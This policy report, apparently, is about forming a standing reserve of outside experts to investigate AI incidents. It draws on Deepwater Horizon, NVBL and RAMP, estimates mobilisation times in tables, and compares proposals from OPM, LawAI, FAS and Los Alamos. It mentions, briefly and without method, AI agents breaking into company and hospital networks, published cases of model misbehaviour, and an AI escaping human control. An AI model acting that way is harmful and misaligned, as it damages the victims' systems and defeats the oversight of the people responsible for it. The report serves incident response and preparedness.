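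The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has better links to the likely victims than the Department of Energy does, and an equal claim on the national laboratories' time. If most AI crises turn out to be intrusions into hospitals, banks and water companies, DHS should lead the response, though it would have to borrow much of the AI expertise.

The White House could settle disputes between all of them, but it has no laboratory or permanent technical staff for this work. Experience at Fukushima also suggests that the leaders of an emergency team should have some protection from constant requests by senior officials.

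A new team would also have to stay in practice. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has its own radiation field team. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA National Center for Radiation Field Operations' Preparedness* (2025) found that the team was not fully prepared for its only emergency response in the period under review. This is only one case, but a team that deploys every week will probably notice missing equipment sooner than one that rarely deploys. An AI team could stay in practice by helping with pre-release tests and minor incidents.

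DOE is probably the best place for the list of members, the on-call system and the secure rooms, because it already runs all three for NEST. CAISSI should direct the technical work and arrange access to models. The FBI should lead the wider response if the main problem is a crime, and CISA should lead if it is damage to infrastructure. NEST already divides the work similarly, with DOE supplying the experts and the FBI running the case. The agencies would need to put the arrangement in writing, including who can activate the team and who pays when an incident has nothing to do with energy. Otherwise each department could assume that an AI attack on a bank was the other's job, as happened with the aerial surveys.

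## How long would mobilisation take?

NEST can send people within hours because its contracts, clearances and equipment are already in place. Laboratories and universities have also joined emergencies with very little prepared in advance, and in three well-documented cases they were doing useful work within about 11 to 44 days. Mobilising them for an AI incident would probably take a similar time. If the developer cooperated, useful outside help might take ten days to two months to reach an unprepared government, and three to eight days to reach a prepared one.

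### The Deepwater Horizon spill, 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and left a BP well pouring oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Sandia Lab News's *Behind the scenes of Deepwater Horizon* (2026) reports that in May Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos to send experts to BP's crisis centre in Houston. The Department of the Interior's *Secretaries Salazar and Chu Lead Administration Team* (2010) shows that laboratory staff were meeting BP's engineers there by 12 May. A trade site's copy of the announcement, *Secretaries Chu and Salazar Lead Administration Team*, adds that the laboratories were already measuring pressures in the failed safety valve and analysing the riser, the pipe that had connected the well to the rig. The work began no more than 11 days after the request and 22 days after the explosion.

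One of Sandia's early tasks was to work out how many pipes were inside a kinked section of the riser, judging from the outside shape of the kink. Engineers needed to know this before they could plan how to intervene. Sandia also used simulations to explain why the safety valve had failed to seal the well, and investigators later confirmed the explanation when they examined the recovered equipment.

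The Department of Energy counted more than 150 laboratory staff who had helped with the Deepwater Horizon spill, with at least six to eight in Houston at any time. Six Berkeley Lab scientists joined later, dropping their own work for the first two weeks of June to estimate how much oil was escaping, according to R&D World's *Looking back on the race to estimate oil flow from Deepwater Horizon*.

The department's account does not say who paid for the laboratories' work. Federal law requires the company responsible for an oil spill to pay for the clean-up, but it is unclear how much of this work BP covered.

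Officials who took part in the Deepwater Horizon response wrote two reviews of it. Chu and Sandia's director, Tom Hunter, co-wrote both, so neither is independent. McNutt, Chu and colleagues, in *Applications of Science and Engineering to Quantify and Control the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, credit the mix of government, university and industry scientists with solving several problems that nobody had anticipated. Lubchenco, McNutt and colleagues (2012), in *Science in support of the Deepwater Horizon response*, stress how heavily the response depended on scientific advice.

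### The National Virtual Biotechnology Laboratory, 2020

The CARES Act, a US pandemic relief law signed on 27 March 2020, gave the national laboratories $99.5 million for coronavirus research and for running their facilities. On 16 April, DOE announced the National Virtual Biotechnology Laboratory (NVBL), which gave outsiders a single point of contact for all 17 laboratories.

The virtual laboratory had a first result by 28 April, according to the American Institute of Physics' *DOE Launches 'Virtual' National Lab to Counter Coronavirus* (2020). Laboratory scientists had found that Americans sharply cut their travel before most states told them to stay at home. This was 32 days after the law and 12 days after the announcement, though some of the work may have begun earlier.

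A more practical result came in the same month. Testing companies were short of tubes for nasal swabs, and the laboratories and Coca-Cola found that the small plastic blanks used to make its drink bottles would work instead. One testing company began taking delivery of 2 million of them in April, according to the Department of Energy's *Report on Rapid R&D Solutions to the COVID-19 Crisis* (2021). Work that needed a factory or a regulator took longer. A new mask from one of the laboratories' partners was certified in September.

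DOE organised the work into five teams and asked each to choose projects it could finish in six months. Hundreds of people took part, judging by the report's 16 pages of names. One group that used the money to search for drugs had over 200 researchers, according to *Targeting SARS-CoV-2 with AI- and HPC-enabled Lead Generation* (2020).

In October a senior DOE official listed what had helped (Kung, 2020, *NVBL Symposium Closing Remarks*): involving every laboratory from the start, agreeing on what the problem was, choosing and funding projects quickly, getting staff released in time, and meeting weekly. DOE wanted to keep the programme going, so its praise deserves less weight than the dates it gives. The programme's funding is also a poor guide to an AI crisis, because Congress acted after the virus had closed much of the country and would be unlikely to pass a law in response to an AI agent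 hacking three companies.

### Volunteers for pandemic modelling, 2020

Britain's pandemic modelling committee, SPI-M, was about as big as CAISSI. Just over 20 academics attended its meetings in January 2020, according to *Getting the most out of maths* (Dangerfield, Abrahams and colleagues, 2022). By March, ministers were asking for more than they could produce. On 25 March, Mike Cates, a Cambridge professor acting for the Royal Society, the national science academy, asked Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, to help set up a volunteer programme. Two days later, EPCC had a survey ready and the means to process it.

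The Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP) programme received about 1,800 offers of help in six days, half of them from groups, according to EPCC's *Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP) initiative* (2020). Using them took longer, according to progress notes in the Royal Society's *Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic*. By 16 April the organisers had found about 70 people whose skills matched urgent requests from SPI-M's teams, often because they knew a less common programming language. The organisers said that month that they had more people than they could use within weeks or even months. On 8 May they reported that volunteers had contributed to research for the government's scientific advisers, and by 15 June at least 200 volunteers were at work.

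RAMP began without a budget, and its volunteers worked in their spare time or while on furlough. The University of Edinburgh lists a public grant of £216,531 that started in June.

Ackland, Panovska-Griffiths and colleagues (2022), in *The Royal Society RAMP modelling initiative*, conclude that thousands of volunteers could start within days in an emergency if someone created a structure for them fast enough. RAMP's dates support this for self-contained tasks, since its reviewers often assessed a new study within 24 to 48 hours, but finding people who could join an existing team took three weeks. Dangerfield and colleagues, who include Cates, a co-author of the first paper, put more weight on existing contacts. They found that well-meaning offers from newcomers had added to the load on already overstretched experts.

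| Case | Start | First useful work | Elapsed time | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon | Request in May 2010 | By 12 May | 11 days at most | Over 150 | Unclear |
| NVBL | Law signed 27 March 2020 | By 28 April | 32 days at most | Hundreds | $99.5 million from Congress |
| RAMP | Request on 25 March 2020 | By 8 May | 44 days at most | At least 200 by mid-June | None at first, then £216,531 |

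All three are successes that the participants thought worth writing about. People seldom review failed attempts, so mobilisation may typically take longer.

### A formula for an AI incident

Officials can look for people, negotiate access to the model and find computers at the same time. The team cannot start until all three are in place, and then it needs some time to learn the developer's tools and the model's normal behaviour. This gives a simple formula:

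Mobilisation time = the longest of (people, access, computing) + onboarding

Suppose a company rents out an AI agent that looks after computer systems for thousands of businesses. On a Monday morning, CAISSI learns that some copies of the agent have broken into three other companies' networks. The developer wants to help. CAISSI asks for six laboratory scientists and six university researchers to run the agent in an isolated imitation of one network and find out how often it attacks and what triggers the attacks. The evidence belongs to companies, so most of the team need no security clearance. Two of the laboratory scientists already have clearance and will check whether a foreign state was involved.

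| Step | Nothing arranged | Arranged in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or work order | 3 to 28 days | 1 to 3 days |
| Release from other work | 2 to 7 days | 1 to 2 days |
| People, total | 5 to 35 days | 2 to 5 days |
| Agreement with the developer | 7 to 42 days | 0 to 1 day |
| Delivery of logs and a copy of the model | 1 to 7 days | 1 to 2 days |
| Access, total | 8 to 49 days | 1 to 3 days |
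| Finding and freeing AI chips | 3 to 14 days | 1 day |
| Adapting the software | 3 to 21 days | 0 to 2 days |
| Computing, total | 6 to 35 days | 1 to 3 days |
| Onboarding | 2 to 10 days | 1 to 3 days |
| Mobilisation time | 10 to 59 days | 3 to 8 days |

Most of these figures are estimates. The 42 days for an agreement is roughly how long METR and Anthropic took this summer, and the seven days is a guess at how quickly lawyers could finish one if they worked on nothing else. The shorter software times are for Nvidia machines, and the longer ones are for AMD or Intel machines. The chip figures assume a commercial cloud or a supercomputer director who is willing to help, because NAIRR's start-up route alone could take five weeks.

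### Nothing arranged

Access to the model determines how long mobilisation takes in both the fastest and slowest cases. In the fast case, CAISSI waits eight days for the model, and the team takes two more to settle in. In the slow case, the researchers and chips are ready after five weeks, then wait another two weeks for the developer to grant access.

The slow total could exceed 59 days, because the table assumes that the developer tells engineers how to adapt its software while the lawyers are still talking. If the developer waited until it had delivered the model, the engineers would need up to three more weeks, bringing the total to as much as 80 days. The team could avoid most of the adaptation work by using the developer's own data centre.

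Classifying the whole inquiry could add months for the university researchers, who would then need clearances.

Mobilisation is likely to take longer than the longest typical time given by any one office, so plans should not rely on that figure. If each of the three chains had an even chance of finishing within three weeks, and their delays were unrelated, there would be only a one-in-eight chance of all three finishing in time.

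### Everything arranged

The prepared case assumes that DOE has already approved this type of work at the laboratories and that the universities have signed agreements to lend named staff. An ordinary standing contract would not be enough, because each order under one can take weeks. The case also assumes that the developer has accepted an emergency clause and that engineers have run one of its recent models on the reserved chips.

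Staff availability now determines how long mobilisation takes, because a laboratory or a professor still needs a few days to hand over other work. Onboarding takes up a larger share of the time than before, and only practice beforehand can shorten it much.

Partial preparation would save much less time. If CAISSI had arranged only access, the range would be 8 to 45 days, since it would still have to find the people and adapt the software. If it had arranged only the people, the range would stay at 10 to 59 days, because the cleared experts on call would be ready within the week but would have nothing to examine until it arranged access.

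### If the developer refuses

Investigators who had only the victims' logs and ordinary customer accounts would need people and onboarding but hardly any computing. They could start in 7 to 45 days without preparation, or in 3 to 8 days with it. If the company withdrew the agent, they would have only the logs.

To get the weights or the company's internal records, the government would have to go to court or find another legal power. That could take months, and the estimate would then have no useful upper limit. An emergency clause would strengthen the government's case, but the company could dispute whether the incident was serious enough to trigger it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing to become less reliable as companies have more to lose from transparency. Its *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) therefore recommends that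 officials plan now for compulsory sharing.

### Compared with the pace of incidents

Even three days is too slow for containment, because an agent can copy files or open accounts in seconds. The developer, the victims' own technicians and an institute's permanent staff would have to manage the first day. Outside scientists could still help check whether a fix had worked and whether other models had the same fault.

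A longer wait matters more when incidents come in clusters. Most of OpenAI's 19 published cases of misbehaviour date from May or June, so at least ten happened in those 61 days, or about one every six days. Many may have been minor. At that rate, a team that took 59 days to mobilise would face about ten new cases before it could report anything about the first, compared with about one for a team that took a week.

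Anthropic disclosed its first three intrusions on 30 July and the fourth on 9 September. If CAISSI had called a prepared team on 30 July, the team could have had something useful between 2 and 7 August, before the fourth disclosure. An unprepared team could have had it between 9 August and 27 September, possibly after that disclosure.

All these totals start from the request for help. The Australian government learned in September of a breach that had happened in June, a delay of 63 to 121 days. In the hypothetical incident, preparation saves between 7 and 51 days, so prompt notice from OpenAI would have saved Australia more time than perfect preparation. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report AI risks and possible incidents.

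The spill and the pandemic left more time to mobilise than an AI intrusion may. Oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days, according to NETL (2024), a DOE laboratory that helped estimate the flow rate, so scientists who were at work on day 22 still had 65 days to help. An AI intrusion may be over in an afternoon, and some of the evidence may disappear while the team is still forming.

### Do emergencies dissolve bureaucracy?

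Fifty-nine days may seem implausibly long to anyone who remembers March 2020, when governments did things in a weekend that normally took years. They might act as quickly again if an AI agent shut down hospitals.

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium is the best example. Darío Gil, then at IBM and now head of the Genesis Mission, called the White House science office on a Wednesday to offer the company's supercomputers, and President Trump announced the consortium that Sunday. Jake Taylor, who helped organise it, had spent three years building a similar partnership for quantum technology. In the Belfer Center's *Research Communities*, he attributes the speed to trust from earlier joint work and to very light legal agreements. The computers' owners kept their usual contracts with the scientists who used them.

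Other steps also took less time than usual. The Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematics centre in Cambridge, usually takes about two years to prepare a research programme, but it opened one on pandemics on 5 May 2020 after only weeks of planning. DOE chose and funded projects quickly, and the laboratories, which normally compete for money, worked through one committee. In an AI crisis on a similar scale, it would probably also take less time to agree contracts, release staff and find chips. During the Fukushima accident, however, some Sandia managers were slow to release specialists even while a reactor was melting down.

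The National Science and Technology Council explains that the consortium had no formal partnership agreements, so it could support only publishable research and not confidential work. This made it less useful to companies developing treatments. The organisers had avoided the hard legal work of negotiating such agreements, but investigators who need a company's model weights will have to do it.

RAMP also had trouble getting access to patient records. In May 2020 its organisers called this a serious bottleneck, even for the government's established modellers. In August, about five months into the emergency, they reported that poor access to detailed data had so far kept volunteers' new models from directly informing policy. NSF's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* reports that having data and sharing agreements ready beforehand sped up that consortium's projects.

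Software was also an obstacle. *Developing Distributed High-performance Computing Capabilities of an Open Science Platform* (2023), by a team at Argonne that had advised public health officials, lists moving models to unfamiliar computers among the main gaps the pandemic exposed, along with getting access to large machines and reproducing other people's results. *Pandemic Informatics* (2020) recommends having experts in software and system operations on call for this reason.

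The council notes that the consortium's urgent work also increased staff workloads and delayed other research that needed the same computers.

If an AI crisis cut the times for people and computing to those of the prepared case but left access and onboarding unchanged, the total would still be 10 to 59 days. The objection therefore holds only if urgency also speeds up the agreement with the developer. Urgency did speed up access at Deepwater Horizon, where government scientists were inside BP's crisis centre and working on its equipment within days of Chu's request. But BP badly needed help, and federal law let officials direct its response to the spill. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a comparable law for AI developers.

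## What would turn these bodies into a working reserve?

The US government has started to set up a reserve of outside AI experts, but there is no public sign that it has recruited anyone. Others have proposed a paid and trained reserve corps, standby contracts, new institutions and emergency teams at the weapons laboratories. Most of these proposals would help find people faster, but few would speed up access to a developer's model, which usually takes longer.

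### The reserve that Washington has begun

The White House's June memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, 120 days to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. That period ended on 3 October. On 1 December OPM briefly published a draft recruitment website, according to Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026), which summarises a report in The Washington Sun. A spokesperson said staff had posted it in error.

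Under the draft, volunteers from technology companies would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. They would have to be US citizens with security clearances, and could not advise on matters involving their own employers. Most would probably become special government employees, a temporary status also held by members of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, whose use of it led to many complaints about conflicts of interest. The Office of Personnel Management says it is still working on the rules for the reserve.

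This plan could shorten hiring, but it is poorly suited to the incidents of 2026. Most of those incidents affected companies or civilian agencies, and OPM is not required to consult Commerce, so CAISSI might not be able to call on the volunteers. If applicants must already hold a clearance, the reserve would also exclude nearly all university researchers. OPM could fix much of this without a new order, because the memorandum calls only for "non-governmental AI talent", which could include professors and probably the contractors' employees who staff the national laboratories.

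### A paid and trained reserve corps

In 2025, LawAI proposed a more complete version called the National AI Reserve Corps. A program office in one agency would recruit people from companies, universities, non-profits and FFRDCs based on their skills, and get them cleared before any crisis. Reservists would keep their ordinary jobs and train together about twice a year. When the office called them up, the government would pay them at ordinary federal rates or somewhat more, and their employers could make up the difference. They would serve as special government employees, a status that limits how many days they can work each year but allows ample time for most investigations.

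LawAI also wants them to have job protection like that of military reservists. Congress gave this protection to FEMA's disaster reservists in 2022.

OPM could create a hiring route for the corps under Schedule A, but LawAI prefers an act of Congress, because only Congress can allow higher pay. The hiring clause could be short, since Congress often grants such powers in a sentence or two of the annual defence bill. Congress would also have to fund the corps, though other agencies could add to that money by paying for the reservists they use.

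A rough budget for 100 reservists, using the federal pay and staffing figures from earlier sections, might look like this:

- A program office of ten people, at $350,000 each, would cost $3.5 million a year.
- Two three-day exercises a year would cost $450,000 in pay, at about $750 a day, and perhaps $300,000 in travel.
- Top Secret clearances start at just over $5,000 each, or about $500,000 for everyone, mostly in the first year.

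The total is about $4.8 million in the first year and $4.3 million a year after that. Calling up 12 reservists for 20 working days would add $180,000. The annual total is still far below the $16 million that NEST's spending would imply, partly because NEST also has full-time teams and a lot of equipment. Neither figure includes AI chips.

The choice of agency would affect who joins. Several researchers at frontier companies told LawAI they would be less likely to work for a Homeland Security program because of the department's bureaucracy and some of the work it does. OPM is supposed to set up its own reserve in coordination with Homeland Security.

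### Zero-hour contracts and skill inventories

One cheaper step agencies could take without waiting for Congress is to sign "zero-hour" contracts, under which experts get their clearances and building passes in advance but bill the government only for the hours they work. Like FEMA's standing contracts, these would take months to set up, so agencies would have to sign them well before an incident.

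Zero-hour contracts may suit company staff better than the reserve corps would. A contractor's employees are generally exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to federal employees, so an engineer would not have to sell shares to help for two weeks. The agency would still have to check whether the contractor itself had an interest in the result.

Agencies could also add a crisis clause to contracts they are signing anyway, so that contractors' staff who already have clearances and government computer accounts could switch to working on an incident within days. One of LawAI's interviewees said such terms are already common, but someone has to read the contracts to find out which have them.

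The other cheap measure is an inventory of AI skills. LawAI recommends that each agency record who has which skills and clearances, including the few people who know AI and also biology or cybersecurity, and report the results to OPM. An inventory limited to federal employees would miss nearly everyone at the national laboratories, because they work for contractors. DOE would have to ask each laboratory for a list. With lists from the ten TRAINS laboratories, CAISSI could find a specialist in an afternoon.

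### New institutions at the Commerce Department

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, has published plans for two new bodies under the Commerce Department. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* describes the first, a federally funded research and development center that would test AI models, study how they work and respond quickly to urgent security problems.

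When CAISSI needs help from the national laboratories, Commerce can only ask DOE for it. Commerce could give work directly to a new laboratory that it sponsored, and that laboratory could also pay more than the civil service does. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government workers, and senior researchers often earn five times the limit or more.

A small version with a few dozen researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The memo compares the full version to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Commerce could set up the laboratory under existing rules, but Congress would have to fund it. The rules require Commerce to show that no existing body meets the need and that the department has enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. CAISSI's small staff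 might make the second condition harder to meet.

Recent centers of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up. For example, the government first announced MITRE's cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded the contract in September 2014. If Commerce gave notice in January 2027, its AI laboratory might open in mid-2028.

The second plan, in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would enlarge CAISI itself. The new center would have 80 to 150 technical staff and a division for emergencies. Its director would advise the president on AI risks and could call an urgent meeting of senior national security officials. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

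Much of the set-up money would go to a building that has no outside network connection and is secure enough to protect model weights from foreign governments. The memo suggests 128 to 512 AI chips. Even with only 80 GB of memory each, these could hold two to ten copies of the 2-trillion-parameter example model, each with fifty long runs. The center would borrow time at the national laboratories for less sensitive work.

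The national center is the only one of these plans that deals directly with access to models. In its first six months, staff would add emergency terms to the center's voluntary agreements with developers. The White House would also study whether the government needs new powers to demand evidence, like those of the agency that investigates plane crashes. Full capacity by early 2027, the original hope, is now out of reach because the plan's timetable requires at least 18 months.

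### Existing centers as assessors

Under Mingyan Liu's October proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, the Defense Department would name some of the research centers it already sponsors as outside assessors of frontier models, without creating a new institution. Officials would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another layer of review takes time and money, but thinks the burden is manageable because the centers already have most of what they would need.

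Liu has pre-release tests in mind, but they could also help in an emergency. If a model broke into a hospital's computer systems in June, a team that had assessed it in March would already know how it normally behaves, which could save much of the time newcomers would need to learn the model. However, the centers' agreements limit their work for others, which protects their independence but could make it harder for CAISSI to borrow them.

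### Emergency teams at the weapons laboratories

Generous and colleagues, writing from Los Alamos in November 2025, worry instead that AI has made scientific progress less predictable than defence plans assume. Between 1994 and 2016, for example, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, researchers would have had to wait until the 2070s for the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold soon achieved.

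One proposal is for an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility where AI agents would look for new weapons and weaknesses before an enemy found them. Under the same proposal, a separate unit inside the laboratories, protected from the usual procedures, would try out new ways of working.

Their proposals for an AI that escapes human control are closer to a reserve. They want an isolated machine for studying such systems, with teams and equipment ready in advance, so that no time is lost finding a safe place to run a dangerous model. But they devote only a few sentences to the idea, give no budget, team size or timetable, and say that Congress would have to pass legislation. The AI factory would not help much by itself, because its computers would presumably be busy with weapons research when an incident happened.

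### What Congress and others have done

The bill to establish CAISSI in law would authorise $20 million a year for the 2027 to 2032 financial years. An authorisation only sets a limit, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. At $350,000 per employee, $20 million would pay for 57 people, with nothing left for computing. The $100 million in Representative Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have paid for 285.

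Roll Call reported that Brian Babin, the House Science Committee's chairman, also supports a higher figure and promised to work on it. But the bill, like the NAIRR bill, had not reached the House floor by mid-September, and it will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it.

Horizon has moved faster. In June it launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place experienced technical and policy specialists in federal offices as soon as possible. Fellows add to an agency's everyday staff, so they are not a reserve, but some could supervise one, which CAISSI badly needs.

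OPM's larger program, the US Tech Force, launched in December 2025 and places technologists in government for limited periods, mainly to modernise government systems. LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that OPM recruits the fellows but other agencies have to hire, train and pay them, which could cause delays. In March 2026, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* suggested adding a Tech Force Reserve for people who do not want to interrupt their careers. Trump ordered OPM to create a reserve about two months later.

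### The proposals compared

Asterisks mark rough estimates.

| Proposal | Cost | Time to set up | New law needed? | Delay removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill inventories | Staff time | Months | No | Finding people |
| Zero-hour contracts | Clearances, then hours worked | Several months or more | No | Contracts and clearances |
| National AI Reserve Corps | $4 million to $16 million a year for 100 people* | A year or more* | Not strictly, but it would help | Hiring, clearances and some onboarding |
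| OPM's strategic reserve | Not public | Ordered in June 2026, not yet open | No | Hiring |
| Commerce AI laboratory | Tens of millions of dollars a year, or about $130 million at full size | About 18 months | Only funding | Waiting for DOE's consent |
| National center | $155 million to $275 million, then $67 million to $155 million a year | At least 18 months | Yes | Access to models, secure computing |
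| Existing centers as assessors | Not public | Months* | Probably not | Contracts, secure space and some onboarding |
| Weapons laboratory teams | Not public | Not public | Yes | Finding people and an isolated machine |
| CAISSI bill | Up to $20 million a year | Depends on Congress | Yes | Lack of supervisors |
| Horizon's fellowship | Not public | Launched in June 2026 | No | Ordinary hiring |

The cheapest proposals could start first, but they mostly help to find and hire people. In the example of the intruding agent, mobilisation still took 10 to 59 days when only the people were arranged in advance, because the team had to wait for access to the model. CAISSI should therefore negotiate emergency access with developers before it spends much on a reserve. The negotiations would cost little more than lawyers' time, though developers would have to agree.

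### Is there a British equivalent?

The UK seems to have no public plan for a standing AI reserve. The nearest model is Industry 100, a scheme in which companies lend specialists to the National Cyber Security Centre part-time and keep paying their salaries. UK AISI could copy it with universities, starting with its former secondees and the researchers it funds.

Keeping 50 researchers in practice for five days a year would cost £125,000 if each costs £10,000 a month, or about £500 a working day. That is about 0.2% of the institute's £66 million budget. The reserve would probably need no new law, but the institute would have to sponsor clearances for anyone who might see secret evidence.

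### Objections to a standing reserve

A reservist's knowledge of AI can go out of date within months. LawAI argues that because reservists keep their ordinary jobs, their employers keep their skills current at no cost to the government. This works well for someone who trains models at a company, but a laboratory physicist or professor who seldom works with the internals of a frontier model would need regular practice on new models. Clearances can also lapse, and a contractor's employee who has had no access to classified information for more than 24 months needs a new clearance.

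Employers may also refuse to release people just when the government needs them. LawAI accepts that a crisis could make the same experts more valuable to their own organisations. OPM has persuaded companies including Cisco and Scale AI to nominate employees for temporary government service, but nominating someone for a planned posting is much easier than releasing them at short notice.

A longer list would help. If each reservist had a one-in-three chance of being free, a list of 50 would fill a team of 12 more than nine times in ten. That calculation assumes that each reservist's availability is independent of the others', which is doubtful. If an AI agent were attacking companies everywhere, every security firm would want to keep its staff. Laboratories and universities have fewer customers to protect, so they would probably be more dependable. Their contracts should still require them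 to release named people, and should pay the institutions for the disruption.

Exercises are expensive for a small institute. The $750,000 estimated above for two a year is 7.5% of what Congress gave CAISSI for 2026, and its staff would also have to design them. LawAI suggests holding exercises alongside big AI conferences, which many reservists would attend anyway. Teams could also practise online with the published models that contain planted faults. CAISSI could start with 20 reservists instead of 100, which would cut pay and travel to about $150,000.

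The most serious objection is political. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* describes Trump's order for a reserve as an implicit admission that the government cannot permanently hire the AI experts it would need in a crisis. That may be true of the hundreds it might need for a month, but it is a poor reason for having too few permanent staff to direct them. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in the year to June, according to Horizon. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted by Dagens, says outside advisers alone would be only a "band aid".

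A reserve need not weaken permanent staffing, but a budget office could easily use it to do so. Congress could make this harder by tying the size of the reserve to the number of permanent staff, for instance by funding five reservists for every permanent specialist who can supervise them. CAISSI has about 20 staff, not all of them free to supervise, so it could have at most about 100 reservists and would lose five for each supervisor's job it cut.
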